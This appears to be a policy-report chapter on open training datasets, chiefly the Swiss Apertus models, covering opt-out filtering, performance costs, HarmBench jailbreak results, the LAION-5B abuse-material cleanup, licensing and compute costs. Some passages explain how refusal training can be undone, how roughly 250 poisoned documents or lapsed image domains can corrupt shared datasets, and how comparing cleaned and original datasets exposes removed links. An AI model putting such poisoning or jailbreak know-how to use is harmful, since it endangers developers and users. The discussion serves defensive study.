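Apertus is the most detailed example of a model whose developers followed strict data rules from the start. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Its two versions have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Much of the text came from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2.

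Common Crawl follows only the robots.txt rules in force on the day it copies a page. The Apertus team looked up the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest domains. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted all its pages, including copies from as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens. The team kept pages from sites whose files it could not find.

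The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It trained toxicity classifiers in nine languages and deleted the worst-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each. Because that share is the same however much abuse a language contains, the filter probably deletes some harmless writing. The team did not apply it to the other 1,800 or so languages, to code and maths, or to the educational datasets.

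The EU summary for version 1.5 (Apertus, 2026), published eleven months after the first release, lists the same rules. It adds that the team excludes "share-alike" works, whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the project's summary and found only minor faults, such as a wrongly formatted date.

### What the rules cost in ability

Members of the same team measured how respecting opt-outs affects a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full FineWeb-Edu and one from a version without the sites that had opted out. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8 per cent. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the data, the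 average was 42.6 per cent.

The model trained on the smaller dataset did worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false claims written to mislead it. It also did worse on medicine, because several big health publishers had opted out. Its general knowledge probably held up because other sites repeat the same information. Fan and colleagues removed the *New York Times*'s own site and found that the share of documents containing a passage from the newspaper fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. A safety filter that only blocked websites would also miss copies on other sites.

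Apertus is still much weaker than commercial models. On six tests held out until the end, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 51.4 per cent, against 65.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. Given Fan and colleagues' results, the opt-outs probably explain little of this gap, although nobody has repeated their experiment on a large model. OLMo 2, another model trained on public data, scored 58.3 per cent with fewer than half as many parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Apertus 1.5* that the team set the first version's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, too low. Newcomers are more likely to make such mistakes because they have had less practice.

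Users have mixed opinions of Apertus. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments, including one that translates sensitive documents for the canton of Ticino. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models. The Zurich agency Liip has tested it but has not used it for clients. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

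### Apertus's safety results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues said they filtered their pretraining data because users can undo an open-weight model's refusal training. Their filters removed opted-out material, personal details and toxic text, but not hazardous biology, although the same argument would have supported removing it.

They decided not to train the model to resist jailbreaks, leaving that to the companies that deploy it. They published results on HarmBench, a test of how often a model produces harmful answers:

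| Model | Developer | Plain harmful requests | Requests using human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European research consortium | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 50.6% | 51.2% |
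| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 53.5% |

Two publicly funded models did better than those from Meta and Google, so developers with small budgets do not have to release less safe models, by this measure. But the test mostly measures refusals, not what Apertus learned about weapons. The team also questioned the models by hand about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found nothing serious enough to delay the release. The models' limited ability may be one reason, as the larger one scored 30.6 per cent on GPQA's science questions, where guessing would score 25. The missing filter will matter more if later versions become good at science.

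### LAION-5B

Public image datasets have had a more serious problem. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used the links to download the images, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the dataset.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. He used classifier scores to narrow the search and fingerprints to match known images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the cases. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and other child-protection groups.

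That is about one link in 2.5 million, far too few for a sample check like China's to find. LAION had filtered its data for unsafe images, but the material still reached everyone who used the list. Outsiders could find it only because the list was public, and they cannot search a large company's private image collection in the same way.

One repair then served every future user, but it could not fix models that developers had already trained, or every old copy of the list. It also carried a risk, since anyone with both versions could compare them to find the links that LAION had removed. LAION reduced this risk by removing a much larger group of mostly harmless links at the same time. If a publisher removed hazardous biology from a text dataset but the original stayed online, an attacker could find the removed pages in the same way. Removing extra harmless pages would make the comparison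 less useful to an attacker, but the dataset would lose some science text.

The weakness remains in version 1.5 of Apertus, which can understand images. Xu and colleagues mostly rely on the filtering already done by the publishers of image and audio datasets. They block some websites to protect the supercomputing centre's network, but state that this is not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. They also found smaller inherited faults. For example, some captions in one public dataset still contained fragments of the instructions given to the AI model that wrote them, and Apertus occasionally repeated those instructions.

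### Liability, upkeep and tampering

A developer cannot pass its duties under the EU's AI Act to the publisher of a free dataset. Kandpal and colleagues explain that the open licences on Dolma and FineWeb cover only the collection, so whoever wrote each page keeps the copyright to it. A start-up that sees "open licence" may believe it has permission that the dataset's publisher cannot give. Copyright owners have also forced the removal of public datasets, including the Pile, a predecessor of the Common Pile.

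Public datasets also go out of date. Websites change their robots.txt files, authors change licences, and the Common Pile's licence information dates from late 2024. A developer that downloads FineWeb today and wants to respect current opt-outs, as the Apertus team did, has to apply them itself. The team has published its filtering tools, which will make this much easier for other developers. But a university project may end when its grant does, and nobody has a duty to keep a free dataset current.

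An attacker can gain more by poisoning a dataset that many developers share, because the roughly 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed could affect everyone who trained on it. Datasets published as lists of links are also vulnerable because someone can buy a lapsed web address and replace the picture behind it. Publishers can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of each original image. The Apertus team deliberately added a small set of poisoned examples to its training data and published them so that other researchers can study the effects in a large model.

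### Is data a barrier to entry?

If newcomers can train on free data, a duty to source data lawfully might not hurt them much. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that data does not keep newcomers out. They can download open datasets, scrape the web, buy licences or generate synthetic text, and by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper treats data as a capital cost, which counts as a barrier only if it harms consumers more than a remedy would. Under this demanding definition, a start-up that could not raise the money for data would not face a barrier if capital markets were working well.

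The legal scholar Kristelia García thinks licensing deals are putting start-ups at a disadvantage. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, and Amazon has a deal with the *New York Times*. Start-ups cannot pay such sums or offer publishers privileged access to new AI tools. García adds that older human writing is becoming more valuable as AI-generated text fills the web. García proposes a compulsory licence for material sold under exclusive deals. The buyer would have exclusive access for perhaps six months, and then any developer could use the material at a price set by law, slightly below what the publisher would get in a fair private deal. Publishers could avoid the compulsory licence by not selling exclusive rights.

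The experiments support the Mercatus Center on general knowledge and García on some specialised subjects. Fan and colleagues removed all the news sites they could list from the training data and performance barely fell, which suggests that a newspaper archive is less of an advantage than its price implies, at least for a small model. Removing medical publishers had a larger effect.

Kandpal and colleagues tested much stricter sourcing by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the filtered Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as models of the same size trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 1 and 2. But to reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

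The definition of acceptable text also affects model quality. KL3M excludes even share-alike works and consists almost entirely of government documents. In a comparison of small models, the one trained on KL3M did worse on every test than the one trained on the Common Pile. Data is a modest obstacle for newcomers under the EU's opt-out system, which removed less than a tenth of Apertus's text. It would become a serious obstacle if the law allowed free use only of openly licensed material, because incumbents could buy the rest.

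Neither side's evidence establishes how valuable private user data is. A company with hundreds of millions of users can learn from their conversations which answers work, and no public dataset offers similar data at that scale.

### Computing and public money

Computing power is a bigger obstacle than text for most newcomers that want to pretrain a model. Anyone can download FineWeb free, but the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about two thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and delays. The team estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $15 million to $22 million, before salaries and experiments.

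Public computing power is also scarce. Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 on half the tokens they had planned, because the next Apertus project needed the machines. They think this is one reason the model is hardly better than the small version at understanding images and sound. Swissinfo reports that Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power and that this allocation is debated.

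Public datasets depend on a mix of sponsors. Ai2 paid the staff who built Dolma, while the chipmaker AMD and Finland's CSC supplied computing for OLMo on the LUMI supercomputer. The Mozilla Foundation, a venture capital firm and Canada's research council supported the Common Pile. *Common Corpus* (2025) credits the French culture ministry, the state's digital agency and the public supercomputing body GENCI. The dataset is also part of the preparation for the Alliance for Language Technologies, a consortium EU countries plan to use to share language data and tools.

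In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Its AI Continent Action Plan, published two months later, added "data labs" at publicly supported computing centres to collect and organise good data for developers. Shared computing would help the few entrants that pretrain models, and shared data would help them more if somebody had already removed the most hazardous material. Running a *Deep Ignorance*-style filter over a dataset the size of FineWeb would cost about €200,000, or one hundred-thousandth of the gigafactory fund.
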